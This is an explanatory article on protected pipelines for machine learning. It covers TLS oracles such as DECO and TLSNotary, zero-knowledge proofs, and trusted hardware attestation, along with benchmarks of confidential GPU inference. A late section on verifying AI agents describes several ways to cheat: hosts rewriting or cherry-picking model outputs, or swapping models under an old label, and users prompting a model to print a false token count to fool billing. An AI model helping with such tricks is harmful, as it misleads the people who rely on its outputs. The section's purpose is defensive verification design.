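# Props (protected pipelines) for machine-learning security: proving where data came from, how a model was trained and which model answered

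## What a protected pipeline is

A protected pipeline, or prop, carries data from a website into a machine-learning model, keeps the data private on the way, and gives outsiders evidence of where the data came from and what the model did with it. The data, such as bank statements, health records and e-mail, mostly sits behind a login. The name and the idea come from *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (2024), a short proposal by the computer scientists Ari Juels of Cornell Tech and Farinaz Koushanfar of the University of California San Diego. The proposal applies existing techniques to machine learning and adds little new technology. Most of the techniques were already used in blockchain systems, where people also need private data that strangers can trust, and Juels and Koushanfar had helped design some of them in earlier work.

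One of the paper's two examples is a loan application. Bob wants to borrow from PrivaLoan, a fictional lender that decides applications with a model M. He logs in to his bank and fetches a set of documents X, such as his transaction statements. The lender's app runs M on X on Bob's phone and gets a decision Y. The app then produces a proof that Y = M(X) and that X came from a bank or broker on the lender's approved list. PrivaLoan receives Y and the proof, but not X.

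Today Bob would download his statements and upload them to the lender's portal. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Juels co-edited, identifies two problems with this. The lender cannot tell whether Bob edited the file, and it now stores his financial data, so a breach of its systems would hurt him and expose the lender to liability.

Juels and Koushanfar want a prop to provide privacy and integrity. Privacy here means what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow in ways that fit the purpose for which someone shared it. For example, a bank statement shared for a loan decision should not end up in a marketing database. Integrity, the second property, means that whoever uses the data, or a model that depends on it, gets proof that the data came from a trustworthy source.

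Privacy in this sense is weaker than secrecy, because Y reveals something about X. PrivaLoan can infer from a refusal that Bob's finances didn't meet M's criteria. A "model" that printed Bob's account balance would still satisfy Y = M(X), so Bob's protection depends on what M outputs as well as on the proof. PrivaLoan gives up some secrecy too, since Juels and Koushanfar concede that M is in effect public when it runs on applicants' phones. A lender that wants to keep M secret can run it in a protected cloud environment instead.

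### What there is to prove

An outside checker is anyone who has to judge a claim about a model without running or owning the system. Technical papers call this party the "verifier" and use "prover" for the party who makes the claim and supplies the evidence.

Checkers may want proof of different things. PrivaLoan wants proof of where Bob's documents came from and proof that M, not a more lenient model, produced the decision. It does not need proof of how M was trained, because M is its own model. Bob might want a proof of training, and so might a regulator who suspects that the lender trained M on data it had no right to use. Such a proof is evidence that the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, resulted from a stated procedure on stated data.

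Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Bob's documents can be genuine even if somebody has swapped the model, and a perfect proof that M produced Y doesn't show whether anyone trained M honestly.

### Alice's health record

In the second example, another fictional company, MediModels, is training a diagnostic model, and Alice is willing to contribute her electronic health record X. If she downloaded a PDF from the portal of her provider, BigHospital, and sent it in, MediModels would have to trust that it was real. A competitor or vandal could send fake records until the model was useless. With a prop, Alice logs in to the portal through a MediModels app, which relays her record with proof that it came from BigHospital's site. BigHospital doesn't need to change its servers or know that the app exists.

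Alice's privacy is harder to protect than Bob's because her record, unlike his documents, is shared. MediModels could use federated learning, in which participants train on their own machines and send back only updates to the model, or it could train inside protected hardware. Nobody at the company reads the record in either case. The record may still leak later, since researchers have extracted training data from finished models by querying them. Juels and Koushanfar warn in a footnote that confidential training does not remove that risk.

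Alice can reduce this risk with a filter, a function f that she applies to her record X before sending it. She sends X' = f(X) instead of X, and the prop proves that X' is the result of applying f to an authentic record. The filter might remove her name and address, compress the record, or add noise to it. MediModels learns which filter she used but not what it removed, and can refuse the submission or accept only filters from a list it has already approved.

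The loan case shows why a recipient should be selective about which filters it accepts. If a filter drops every month with an overdraft, the remaining bank data is authentic but misleading.

Since users decide what to release, Juels and Koushanfar suggest that companies could pay them, with the price depending on the filter, or give them a financial stake in the model. They set aside the question of who owns the data and leave each application's developer to enforce the right policy. European data-protection law gives people a right to take their personal data elsewhere, and the 21st Century Cures Act in the United States supports the same for health records, but a photograph of other people taken in a private setting is a harder case.

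### Secure data sourcing

Juels and Koushanfar build props from two parts. One of them, secure data sourcing, shows where X came from. The obstacle is that TLS, the protocol behind https, authenticates a document's source to Alice but not to MediModels. TLS encrypts and authenticates the traffic between Alice's browser and BigHospital's server with secret keys that both of them hold, so Alice could have produced any message that the server could have produced under those keys.

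A digital signature would solve this. The signer holds a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so a signed record can still be verified after many people have passed it on. Some web services do sign certain data, mainly login credentials, in a format called JSON Web Token. But most private-web data is not signed, and it may take a long time for every bank and hospital to upgrade.

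This is why TLS oracles are appealing. These protocols let a user prove to others what a website sent, without any change to the website. Juels has a professional interest in oracles. Chainlink Today's *How Privacy-Preserving Oracles Can Improve Machine Learning Models* introduces him as chief scientist of Chainlink, a company that builds them.

An oracle establishes only where data came from. In an example from Allen and colleagues, an oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it rained.

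### Pinned models

The other part deals with the model, M. The same weights can give a different answer after different preprocessing or with a different random seed, so Juels and Koushanfar also specify the execution environment, E. It includes the hyperparameters (settings chosen by the developer, not learned from data), the steps before and after the model runs, and the seeds. They write the full specification as S = (E, M). A pinned model is a specification S together with a way to prove that the output Y results from applying S to some input X.

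The specification can be exact, in which case PrivaLoan can replicate it, audit it, and probe it for weaknesses. It can also be as loose as the web address of a machine-learning service. The checker then learns little more than that X went to ChatGPT, for example, because such services do not disclose their models and often change them without notice. Juels and Koushanfar call this weaker guarantee model consistency. It lets the company keep its model secret, but a lender who relies on it knows only which company ran the model and cannot reproduce the decision a month later.

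Allen and colleagues describe a way for a company to bind itself to a model's exact weights without publishing them. The method starts from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value. Changing the file changes the value, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same value. A commitment is a short value, often the hash of some data mixed with a random number, that binds its owner to that data. The owner can later reveal the data or prove things about it but cannot change it. A company can publish a commitment to its weights once, then prove that each output came from those weights.

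Commitments also prevent Bob from using different documents in the two proofs in the loan case. He has to prove that X is authentic and that Y = M(X). If nothing ties the proofs together, he can prove the origin of his real bank statement and then run the model on a more favorable one. Juels and Koushanfar require that the proofs compose, and the usual way to do this is for Bob to commit to X once, giving c = Com(X), and to make both proofs about c. The first proof shows that the committed document came from his bank, and the second shows that applying M to that document gives Y. PrivaLoan sees c, Y and the two proofs, but not X.

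One way to prove that Y = M(X) is to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, which could normally inspect or alter anything the program does. The hardware holds a signing key and uses it to produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program running in the TEE by a hash of its code. The attestation can also include the program's output. PrivaLoan checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expected.

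Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a model with weights θ and an input x, the prover computes y = f_θ(x) and publishes y, the commitments Com(θ) and Com(x), and a short proof π. The proof establishes that the committed weights and input produce y. The checker tests π against the published values without seeing the weights or the input, which typically takes far less work than running the model. The system must have soundness, meaning that a checker will accept a false claim only with a stated, very small probability. Using these proofs for machine-learning computations is called zkML.

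### Acquire, compute, attest

Allen and colleagues divide the pipeline into three stages, which are the same for training and for inference (running a finished model on new input). First, oracles acquire data from approved sources and supply proof of its origin. Then a trusted computer, in practice usually a TEE, trains a model on the data or runs an existing one. Finally, the computer releases the result with an attestation listing the pipeline's properties, such as the web sources and the hash of the training software or of the model.

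Before any of this, Alice's app asks the trusted computer for an attestation. It sends her record only if the attestation shows that the machine is running software she trusts. The app checks first because the encrypted channel protects the record only in transit. Encryption would not stop the program that receives the record from forwarding it to an insurer.

The preliminary attestation can also include more specific promises, such as that the machine will delete all the data after training, or that only hospitals on an approved list can use the model. Another possible promise is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. For a privacy parameter ε, including or leaving out Alice's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the probability changes by at most about 10 per cent, so an observer of the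 model learns very little about whether Alice took part.

Juels and Koushanfar mostly skipped this flow in their 2024 proposal. They wrote that secure data sourcing is generally sufficient for privacy-preserving training, and that inference needs a pinned model. That is reasonable for MediModels, which runs the training itself, but a hospital that buys the finished model did not see the training. An attestation that names the training software and the data sources lets the hospital check both, and it gives Alice a reason to contribute.

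Allen and colleagues stress that the security properties of the flow are theoretical. They also describe a transparent variant, for public or private sources, which drops privacy and proves only where the data came from and how it was handled. For example, if a model settles a bet based on a newspaper headline, nobody needs to hide the headline, but the bettors will want to know that the model ran on the real one.

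### How much private data is there?

Juels and Koushanfar say their work is motivated by a shortage of data. Developers are running out of public web data, synthetic data (text that models generate) carries risks, and deals for private data are slow and legally fraught. Juels and Koushanfar write that the deep web, which is everything on the web that can't be scraped, is two orders of magnitude larger than the public web. Allen and colleagues repeat the figure in 2026 for what they call the private web.

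One of the two works that Juels and Koushanfar cite for the size of the deep web is BrightPlanet's *The Deep Web*, a white paper that uses data from March 2000. BrightPlanet sold search technology for the databases it was measuring. It estimated that the deep web was 400 to 550 times the size of the surface web, with 7,500 terabytes of data compared with 19. But it counted searchable databases that ordinary search engines could not index, 95 per cent of which were open to the public without fee or subscription, and it deliberately left out company intranets. Props are meant to reach records behind a login, which are close to the opposite of what BrightPlanet counted.

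*Exploring the Academic Invisible Web* calls BrightPlanet's count "highly questionable". BrightPlanet multiplied an estimated number of databases by a mean size of 5.43 million documents, when the median database held 4,950. Two sites accounted for more than three quarters of the volume of the sixty largest, and much of the material was raw data such as satellite images. A mean times a count does give a total if the sample is fair, so the paper's complaint that BrightPlanet should have used the median is not quite right. But a few huge databases dominate a mean this skewed, so a slightly lopsided sample can make the total far off. The paper's own rough ceiling is 100 billion documents, which is still about 100 times the roughly one billion on the surface web at the time.

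A more recent estimate is much lower, with the whole web, deep web included, about six times the size of the indexed web. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) forecasts that language models will have used up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. It puts the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the whole web at about 3,100 trillion. Both figures are uncertain, especially the first, which has a 95 per cent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

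Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding text from closed platforms and messaging apps would delay the data bottleneck by only about a year and a half, because training sets have been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, even a stock a hundred times larger would be used up in a little over five years. The researchers also doubt that anyone could use most of the extra text, because training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy, social-media text is probably of lower quality than web text, and rival companies hold the data separately. Props address the privacy objection because users consent to the use of their data. They also partly solve the problem of separate holdings, because users rather than platforms start the transfer, but they don't improve the quality of the text.

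So the motive is weak as an argument about the volume of data, but stronger as an argument about kinds of data. Villalobos and colleagues built their whole-web figure from user statistics for large online platforms, so it presumably includes few hospital records, and a diagnostic model has more use for a million authentic patient histories than for another trillion tokens of chat. Allen and colleagues make the related point that synthetic data does not extend coverage beyond the domains a developer already has. The loan case does not depend on a shortage of public data, because PrivaLoan would lack trustworthy documents about Bob however large the public web was.

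### The chip, the mathematics or a second run

Juels and Koushanfar list several ways to implement a pinned model and treat them as complementary. They consider TEEs practical, especially now that graphics processors support them, but in 2024 they thought zkML was practical only for small models. They also suggest having a committee of independent machines each run S on X and then agree on Y. Allen and colleagues describe a similar scheme that needs less computation, in which one party posts a result with a deposit and others have a limited time to rerun the computation and dispute the result.

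The checker has to trust something different in each case. With a TEE, she trusts the chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine not to tamper with it. With a zero-knowledge proof, she doesn't have to trust any operator, only that certain mathematical problems are hard, but the prover has to do extra computation. With a repeated run, she trusts that enough of the people repeating it are honest, or that at least one honest party checks the result.

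Rerunning M is also a poor fit for the loan case, because whoever reruns it needs X, which Bob wants to keep private. A second run therefore suits the transparent variant better, unless the machines that perform it are themselves confidential. Two honest runs on different hardware can also differ in the last decimal places, because computers round as they add and the order of the additions varies.

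Researchers disagree about whether the checker should rely on the chip, the mathematics or a second run, and different parts of the pipeline can use different methods. Bob could use cryptography to prove where his statements came from and a chip to prove how the decision was made. PrivaLoan would then need both proofs to be sound, because forging either a statement or the decision would get Bob the loan.

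## Proving that data came from a named website

Bob can log in to his bank and read his balance, but he can't use the session to prove that balance to PrivaLoan. If he recorded everything that passed between his phone and the bank, then handed over the recording and the keys that decrypt it, PrivaLoan would see a well-formed statement but couldn't tell whether the bank or Bob had written it. Hacking Distributed's *Liberating web data using DECO, a privacy-preserving oracle protocol* (2019) calls TLS "useless" for convincing anyone outside the session.

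### Why the recording proves nothing

TLS works in two stages. In the first, called the handshake, the bank's server presents a certificate and signs a fresh value with its private key, which shows Bob's phone that it has reached the real bank. The phone and the server then agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it. In the second stage, they exchange the pages in chunks called records. The sender attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to each record, a short tag computed from the data and one of the shared keys. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the record if the tags don't match.

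So the bank signs the handshake but not the statement. Only the tag protects the statement, and Bob's phone has the key for making tags, so Bob could forge a page just as Alice could have forged her health record.

A zero-knowledge proof alone can't establish that data came from a particular website. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) starts from a naive protocol in which Bob keeps the encrypted session and proves that it decrypts to a satisfactory statement with valid tags. Because Bob holds the key, he could have encrypted a false statement himself, and the proof would still be correct. To prevent this, either Bob must not hold the key when the data arrives, or someone else must watch it arrive.

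### Sign at the source, or leave the servers alone

Juels and Koushanfar mention two solutions. One is for websites to sign their data, and the best argument for it is that it requires trusting nobody new. PrivaLoan already relies on the bank to report Bob's balance correctly. If the bank also signed the statement, PrivaLoan could check the signature at any later date without help from a third party.

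Designs exist for websites to sign data at two levels, the application and the session. With JSON Web Tokens, the website's application, such as a bank's software, signs particular pieces of data. TLS-N, a proposed extension to TLS 1.3, would have the server sign the session under its existing certificate and let the user redact chunks before passing on the rest.

Zhang and colleagues object that signing requires changes to security-critical code on every server, and that it lets the website decide what users can export. A bank that makes its own loans has little reason to help Bob take his records to PrivaLoan.

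The other way is to work with the servers as they are. Its main advantage is that Bob needs nobody's permission, because a TLS oracle can cover any site that runs standard TLS. But the oracle has to take part while the session is running. If Bob downloaded a statement last year, he can't prove where it came from unless he fetches it again with the oracle present.

Oracles can also act as gatekeepers. Zhang and colleagues point out that an oracle in their system knows which sites its users visit and what type of data they fetch, so it can refuse requests that might, for example, infringe copyright. They expect reputable oracles to publish lists of the sites and claims they will handle. If one oracle refuses Bob's request, he can switch to another, which is easier than changing his bank's software. Users and oracles who break a site's terms of service also risk civil penalties, although US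 federal courts have ruled that such a breach is not in itself a crime.

Signing seems to me the cleaner answer wherever a website will do it.

Oracles are for the many sites that won't sign their data. Even with signed statements, Bob would want some of the techniques below, because a signature on the whole statement doesn't hide his transactions.

### Town Crier: a chip fetches the page

Town Crier, the first oracle of this kind, uses a TEE for the whole job. According to its documentation, it consists of a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) that takes requests and a server that answers them inside SGX, Intel's version of a TEE.

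For private data, Bob encrypts his bank password so that only the program in the TEE can read it. The program logs in to the bank over ordinary TLS, fetches the page and works out the answer to the question, such as whether the balance is above 10,000. It discards everything else and releases the answer with an attestation. The session key stays inside the TEE, so neither Bob nor the operator of the machine can use it to forge a page.

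According to Town Crier's website, users need to trust only that SGX "is properly implemented", not any service provider. The operator can see which site the machine contacts and roughly how much data passes, but not the password or the page.

The drawback is that security depends heavily on the chip. Zhang and colleagues note that a broken TEE can leak the contents of the session, including Bob's login details. Comparing answers from several TEEs guards against a false answer but increases the privacy risk, because each machine holds the password and an attacker needs to break only one.

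### DECO: Bob and the oracle split the key

Zhang, Juels and colleagues designed DECO to work without special hardware. Bob and the oracle act together as a single TLS client, and the connection looks ordinary to the bank. They do this with two-party computation, which lets two parties compute a function of their secrets while revealing only the result.

The handshake uses a public point G on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a secret number is easy, but nobody can feasibly recover the number from the result.

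1. The bank picks a secret s_S and sends Y_S = s_S·G with its signature.
2. The oracle checks the signature, picks its own secret s_V, and gives Bob Y_V = s_V·G.
3. Bob picks s_P and sends the bank Y_P = s_P·G + Y_V.
4. The bank computes the shared secret Z = s_S·Y_P, as it would for any customer.

Bob can compute s_P·Y_S and the oracle can compute s_V·Y_S. These are the two halves of Z, because

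Z = s_S·(s_P + s_V)·G = s_P·Y_S + s_V·Y_S.

Neither of them knows Z. They feed their halves of Z into a two-party computation, which gives each of them a share of the MAC key k, where k = k_P + k_V. The bank has the whole key.

Bob's request to the bank needs a valid tag, which he can't make alone, so he and the oracle compute it together without the oracle seeing the request. When the bank replies, Bob commits to the encrypted reply by sending it to the oracle. The oracle reveals k_V only after receiving it. Bob could then forge tags, but he can no longer replace the reply he committed to. He checks that the reply is genuine and proves a statement about it.

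That version is for CBC-HMAC, an older type of encryption that uses separate keys for secrecy and for tags. The newer GCM type uses one key for both, and someone who knows that key can find a second key that decrypts the same ciphertext to a different text and still passes the tag check. With GCM, Bob must therefore also commit to his share of the key before he sees the oracle's share.

The oracle learns the bank's name, the general form of the request, the size of the messages and whether the statement is true. It doesn't learn Bob's password or anything else in the reply, even if every oracle involved is dishonest.

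Unlike a signature from the bank, a DECO session is direct proof only to the oracle, the party that held the other share of the key. If PrivaLoan is the oracle, it doesn't have to trust a third party. If a separate oracle takes part and then signs the result, PrivaLoan has to trust that oracle not to conspire with Bob, because together they hold the whole key and could forge anything. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking several independent oracles and requiring a majority to agree.

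### Proving a balance above 10,000

Suppose Bob has 12,400 in his current account and PrivaLoan wants to know only whether he has more than 10,000. They first agree on the statement to prove and on a template for the request, such as "fetch the account summary for the customer with this login". Bob fills in the login privately. After the handshake and the request, he has an authentic reply listing his accounts, balances and recent transactions.

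If he revealed the encryption key now, PrivaLoan would see the whole page. DECO lets him reveal only part of it, such as the characters that give the balance. He can also keep those characters hidden and prove in zero knowledge that the number in them is greater than 10,000. PrivaLoan then learns that a page from this bank shows a balance above 10,000, but not the exact figure of 12,400.

If Bob only has to show that certain characters appear somewhere in the session, he can fake his balance with what Zhang and colleagues call a context-integrity attack. Suppose his balance is only 2,000. During the session, he sends customer service a message containing the text "balance: 12,400", then opens his list of sent messages. The bank's server sends those characters back to him with a valid tag, and he can present them as his balance.

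So Bob also has to prove that the number sits in the right place, under the entry for his current account. Proving that he parsed the whole page correctly would take a lot of computation. Instead, he parses the page on his own device, without proof, and then proves just enough about a short extract to establish where on the page it came from. If the bank's format uses each label only once, he only has to prove that the extract comes from the page and is a properly formed label and value. This shortcut depends on the website's format, so somebody has to study each site before writing its proof.

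PrivaLoan's actual loan decision needs more than one comparison, because it applies the model M to all of Bob's documents. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test applications, two people bet on a share price and commit in advance to the share, the target price and the date. The winner then proves that the price page matches those commitments, without revealing those details to the oracle. Bob could use the same method to prove that his bank documents match the commitment c, and leave the proof about M to another system.

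### What the two-party method costs

In the original tests, Zhang and colleagues settled that bet in 13.8 seconds when both machines were in the same region, and in 18.6 seconds when one was in Ohio and the other in Oregon. The zero-knowledge proof took 13 seconds of this. A proof that a student was over 18 took 3.7 seconds. The proofs were between 574 and 1,722 bytes, and the oracle took at most 0.05 seconds to check them. Zhang and colleagues report that Town Crier needed about 0.6 seconds for a similar task.

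These figures make DECO look a little faster than it is. They leave out preparation that the machines can do before the session, which took about 13 seconds between Ohio and Oregon. The bet also used CBC-HMAC, which TLS 1.3 no longer supports. With GCM, the time for the joint work on the request grows with the request's length, from 1.2 seconds for 256 bytes to 9.1 seconds for 2 kilobytes over the same distance. Zhang and colleagues did not build the handshake for TLS 1.3, though they expected it to perform about as well.

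Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for TLS 1.3 in *TrustedARI*. They report that their handshake cuts the data exchanged by 39 per cent and the connection time by up to half, compared with earlier three-party designs. A further step lets both parties put private text into one request. It adds 0.19 seconds and 0.58 megabytes, which they give as increases of 14.29 and 1.36 per cent, implying a baseline of about 1.3 seconds and 43 megabytes. That is a lot of traffic for a request and reply that may total a few kilobytes, and it would matter on Bob's phone.

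Some of the difference may come from Li and colleagues' weaker security model, which assumes that both parties follow the protocol and only try to learn or gain what they can within it. DECO is meant to withstand a party who cheats in any way, as a loan applicant with a reason to lie might.

### Proxy mode: the oracle carries the traffic

Zhang and colleagues also describe a variant in which the oracle relays messages between Bob and the bank. Bob and the oracle still perform the joint handshake, and Bob commits to his share of the key. The oracle then immediately gives him its own share. Bob uses the full key to continue the session alone while the oracle records the encrypted traffic, and afterwards he proves statements about the recording. This variant is faster because the slow joint computation ends with the handshake. Some later designs drop the joint handshake too, which makes them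 simpler still, but they then need another defence against the second-key trick.

The oracle learns which site Bob visits and the size and timing of the messages, but it can't read them. As before, anyone who relies on the oracle has to trust it not to collude with Bob.

PrivaLoan also has to trust the network between the oracle and the bank, which it doesn't in the two-party mode. Bob holds the full key during the session, so he could forge convincing records. The oracle guards against this by taking its records from the bank's side of the connection. But after the handshake, the oracle recognises the bank only by its network address, so an attacker who was working with Bob and could divert or replace traffic on that route could make forged records look as if they came from the bank. Listening in alone wouldn't be enough.

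Zhang and colleagues reply that such attacks are hard to carry out in practice, that oracles in several locations would make them harder, and that monitoring often detects them afterwards, when an issuer could revoke the affected proofs. Revocation works for something like a digital proof of age, but it is less useful to PrivaLoan once Bob has the money. The usual advice is to use the two-party mode when the stakes are high. That seems right, since rerouting the traffic gains an attacker nothing while Bob lacks the key.

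### What is in use

Companies now sell all three kinds of oracle under the name "zkTLS", although the TEE versions need no zero-knowledge proof.

Chainlink has turned both Town Crier and DECO into parts of its Runtime Environment, a platform for running oracle programs. Chainlink Labs' *DECO Research Series #1* describes two additions to the original protocol. One hides the length of private values, which most zero-knowledge proofs reveal. Without it, a proof that hid the digits of Bob's balance could still show that there were seven of them, and so reveal the balance's rough size. The other combines replies from several sessions or websites into one proof, which a lender that wants statements from both a bank and a broker would need.

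TLSNotary, which the Ethereum Foundation supports, is open-source software for the two-party mode. An older system of the same name worked only with versions of TLS that are now obsolete. The current one splits the oracle's two jobs in DECO between a notary, which takes part in the session and signs a commitment to it, and a verifier, to whom the user later shows chosen parts of the session. According to *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), the notary doesn't learn which website the user visited. This improves privacy, but it also prevents the notary from enforcing the list of permitted sites that Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

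The public notary that Grigor and colleagues tested accepted 4 kilobytes of outgoing data and 16 kilobytes of incoming data per session. An account summary in a compact format would fit, but a year of transactions might not. Their own notary handled 64 kilobytes each way. The TLSNotary releases they cite still have alpha version numbers, which suggests the software is not yet mature.

Reclaim relies on a proxy and is adding a version that uses TEEs. zkPass also uses a proxy by default and switches to the two-party mode for servers that don't accept one, although the security advice is to choose the mode based on what is at stake. A lender that accepts these proofs should find out which mode produced each one.

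### When the website is an AI service

Most AI companies offer their models through an API, an interface that other programs call over TLS, so an oracle can treat it like any other website. Grigor and colleagues use this in VET, a framework for checking AI agents, which are programs that let a language model make decisions and act on them. Whoever hosts an agent can rewrite its outputs or impersonate it, and some developers have done so for money. VET attaches evidence to each step the agent takes. For calls to a private API, the evidence is a TLSNotary record, which Grigor and colleagues call a web proof.

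A published document states which service the agent uses, how it builds requests and which notary to trust. The checker verifies the notary's signature, confirms that the request and reply match that document, and compares the reply with what the agent claims to have received. The host can redact its API key and any private instructions.

The delay a web proof adds depends on the length of the exchange and hardly at all on the size of the model, so the method is practical for models of any size. A first short message to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.5 seconds with a web proof and 1.8 seconds without. The 32nd message took 6.6 seconds with a proof, because each request resends the whole conversation. Grigor and colleagues put the typical slowdown at less than threefold, but at the 32nd message four of their five models exceeded that, and the fastest model took almost eight times as long as a direct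 call. Relaying the calls through a TEE, much as Town Crier does, added at most about 20 per cent to the time of a direct call, but the TEE then handles the API key and the prompts in plain text.

They also built a trading agent that uses both methods. It fetches public market prices through the TEE relay and uses web proofs when it asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for trading decisions. Each decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the TEE relay handled both steps. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally.

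The host can still cheat by asking the model the same question several times and publishing only the answer it prefers. It can also present an old proof as new, because VET doesn't yet prove when a call took place. Anyone who obtained the notary's signing key could forge the records.

A web proof also identifies only the server at the other end of the connection. In Grigor and colleagues' tests, the calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o went to RedPill, a company that provides access to other firms' models, so a proof of one of those calls shows what RedPill returned. Li and colleagues designed their handshake for this kind of middleman. The user and the middleman jointly open a connection to the model's actual provider, so the user can confirm which company is answering, and the middleman can't read the prompt or alter the reply. The user then proves the token count given in the reply so that the middleman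 can bill for the call. A user could ask the model to write a false token count in its answer, much like Bob's trick with the customer-service message, so the proof has to show that the number comes from the billing field.

Even a direct connection to the provider does not prove which weights produced the answer. VET assumes that the provider behaves as it claims. The reply may include a model's name, but the provider's server writes that name, and the proof shows only that the server sent it. If the provider switched to a smaller model and kept the old label, every web proof would still pass. A web proof therefore gives only the weaker guarantee that Juels and Koushanfar call model consistency.

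## The case for trusted hardware

Evidence of which weights produced an answer has to come from the machine that runs the model. Supporters of trusted execution environments (TEEs) argue that only a TEE can provide this evidence today for a large model at close to normal speed while hiding both the data and the weights.

Their best argument is that trusted hardware can compute on secrets from different people without revealing them to each other. Suppose PrivaLoan no longer wants to put its model, M, on applicants' phones, and Bob still won't hand over his statements, X. A zero-knowledge proof hides M and X from the checker, but whoever produces the proof needs both, so either Bob gets the weights or PrivaLoan gets the statements. Multi-party computation, which DECO uses in its two-party form, would keep both secret, but it is slow. PUMA, a leading system of this kind for language models,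 takes about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With a TEE, Bob and PrivaLoan each send their encrypted secret to a program that neither can look inside, and the program outputs only the decision.

### How attestation works

Bob and PrivaLoan have to check that program before they send it anything. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with TDX, an Intel TEE newer than SGX. TDX protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) instead of a single program.

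1. The cloud company's software creates the virtual machine from an image that PrivaLoan supplied. Intel's trusted TDX module hashes the image. This hash is the measurement.
2. Bob's app sends a random number, the challenge. The program in the virtual machine copies it into a free field of a report.
3. The processor adds the measurement and computes a MAC over the report with a key that stays inside the chip.
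4. A second protected program on the same machine, the quoting enclave, checks the MAC and then signs the report. The signed report is called a quote.
5. Bob's app checks the signature and follows the chain of certificates from the signing key up to Intel. It looks for its own challenge, so that nobody can pass off an old quote as new, and compares the measurement with the hash of the code that PrivaLoan published.

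The quoting enclave is necessary because Bob's app doesn't have the chip's key, so it can't check the MAC. In practice, the program also puts a fresh public key in the free field. Bob's app encrypts X with that key, so only the program it has just checked can read X. PrivaLoan runs the same check before it releases the key that decrypts its weights, which are not part of the image.

The cloud company could load an altered image, but the measurement would then differ from the published hash. The hash only identifies the program, so somebody still has to read the code, and the build process has to produce the same image every time. Bob can't inspect the weights, so he needs the published program to limit its output, for example to a yes or a no.

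A virtual machine also loads software after it starts. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, warn that attestation of virtual machines mainly covers the initial contents of memory, so it can miss the operating system's kernel and main file system unless the designer adds further checks.

### Adding a GPU

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which Intel's protection doesn't cover on its own. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100 chip and kept it in the Blackwell generation. A GPU in this mode measures its own firmware and settings and signs a report of the measurements, which the checker compares with NVIDIA's reference values. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on session keys and encrypt everything that passes between them.

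Bob's app should check both reports, or confirm that the program it has checked refuses any GPU without a valid report. Otherwise the cloud company could attach an ordinary GPU and read his statements there.

The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange data over direct links. Blackwell encrypts those links too. But Yin and Wang (2026) report in *The Serialized Bridge* that on the B300, a Blackwell chip, the cloud company's software controls the switches between the GPUs, and the attestation covers neither that software nor the routes it sets up. A customer can therefore verify each GPU but not how the company has connected them.

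### What confidential mode costs

Supporters often say that confidential mode slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 per cent and one with 70 billion hardly at all. Both claims come from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024). On one H100 answering one request at a time, the smaller model dropped from 132.4 to 123.3 tokens a second, a loss of 6.85 per cent. When the GPU handled as many requests as it could, the loss was 3.2 per cent. On the H200, a later chip, the corresponding losses were 8.8 and 7.6 per cent.

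The result for the larger model is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhu and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it on one GPU, and it produced only about 2.5 tokens a second in either mode. They say a smooth experience takes about six tokens a second. The compressed weights fill roughly 35 gigabytes and the GPU can read 3,900 gigabytes a second, so its memory speed should allow about 100 tokens a second.

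The larger model ran so slowly that the overhead looks small as a percentage. The 8-billion-parameter model lost about 0.6 milliseconds per token. That delay is about 0.1 per cent of the 400 milliseconds the larger model spent on each token, but it would be about 5 per cent at 100 tokens a second.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on Google's cloud. Throughput fell by 15 per cent for Mistral-7B and 17.5 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper gives these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides them by the confidential throughput instead of the normal throughput. The wait for the first token rose by 22 and 28 per cent respectively.

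Here the larger model lost more, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that larger models lose less. But the Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it does less work per token than Mistral-7B. Both results fit the explanation that confidential mode adds delays around the computation, which matter more when the computation is short.

Confidential mode can slow faster chips proportionally more because transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU, which normally overlap, have to queue, and each small transfer adds a fixed delay. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication on the B300 ran at 99.8 per cent of normal speed, but language models lost 13 to 27 per cent of their throughput. The same software lost about 10 per cent on a slower Blackwell chip. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57 per cent of the loss. Most of these figures come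 from single runs, so they are better evidence of what causes the slowdown than of its exact size.

Better software can remove most of the slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200 with unmodified software. It lost 34 to 39 per cent of its speed because the GPU sat idle while the machine copied each new token back to the processor. With patches that make the copies in the background, a 72-billion-parameter model usually lost around 1 per cent or less. A fixed delay matters less on a larger model, but the paper also reports that the patches brought the time per token on a single GPU back to normal. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and 3 per cent on eight.

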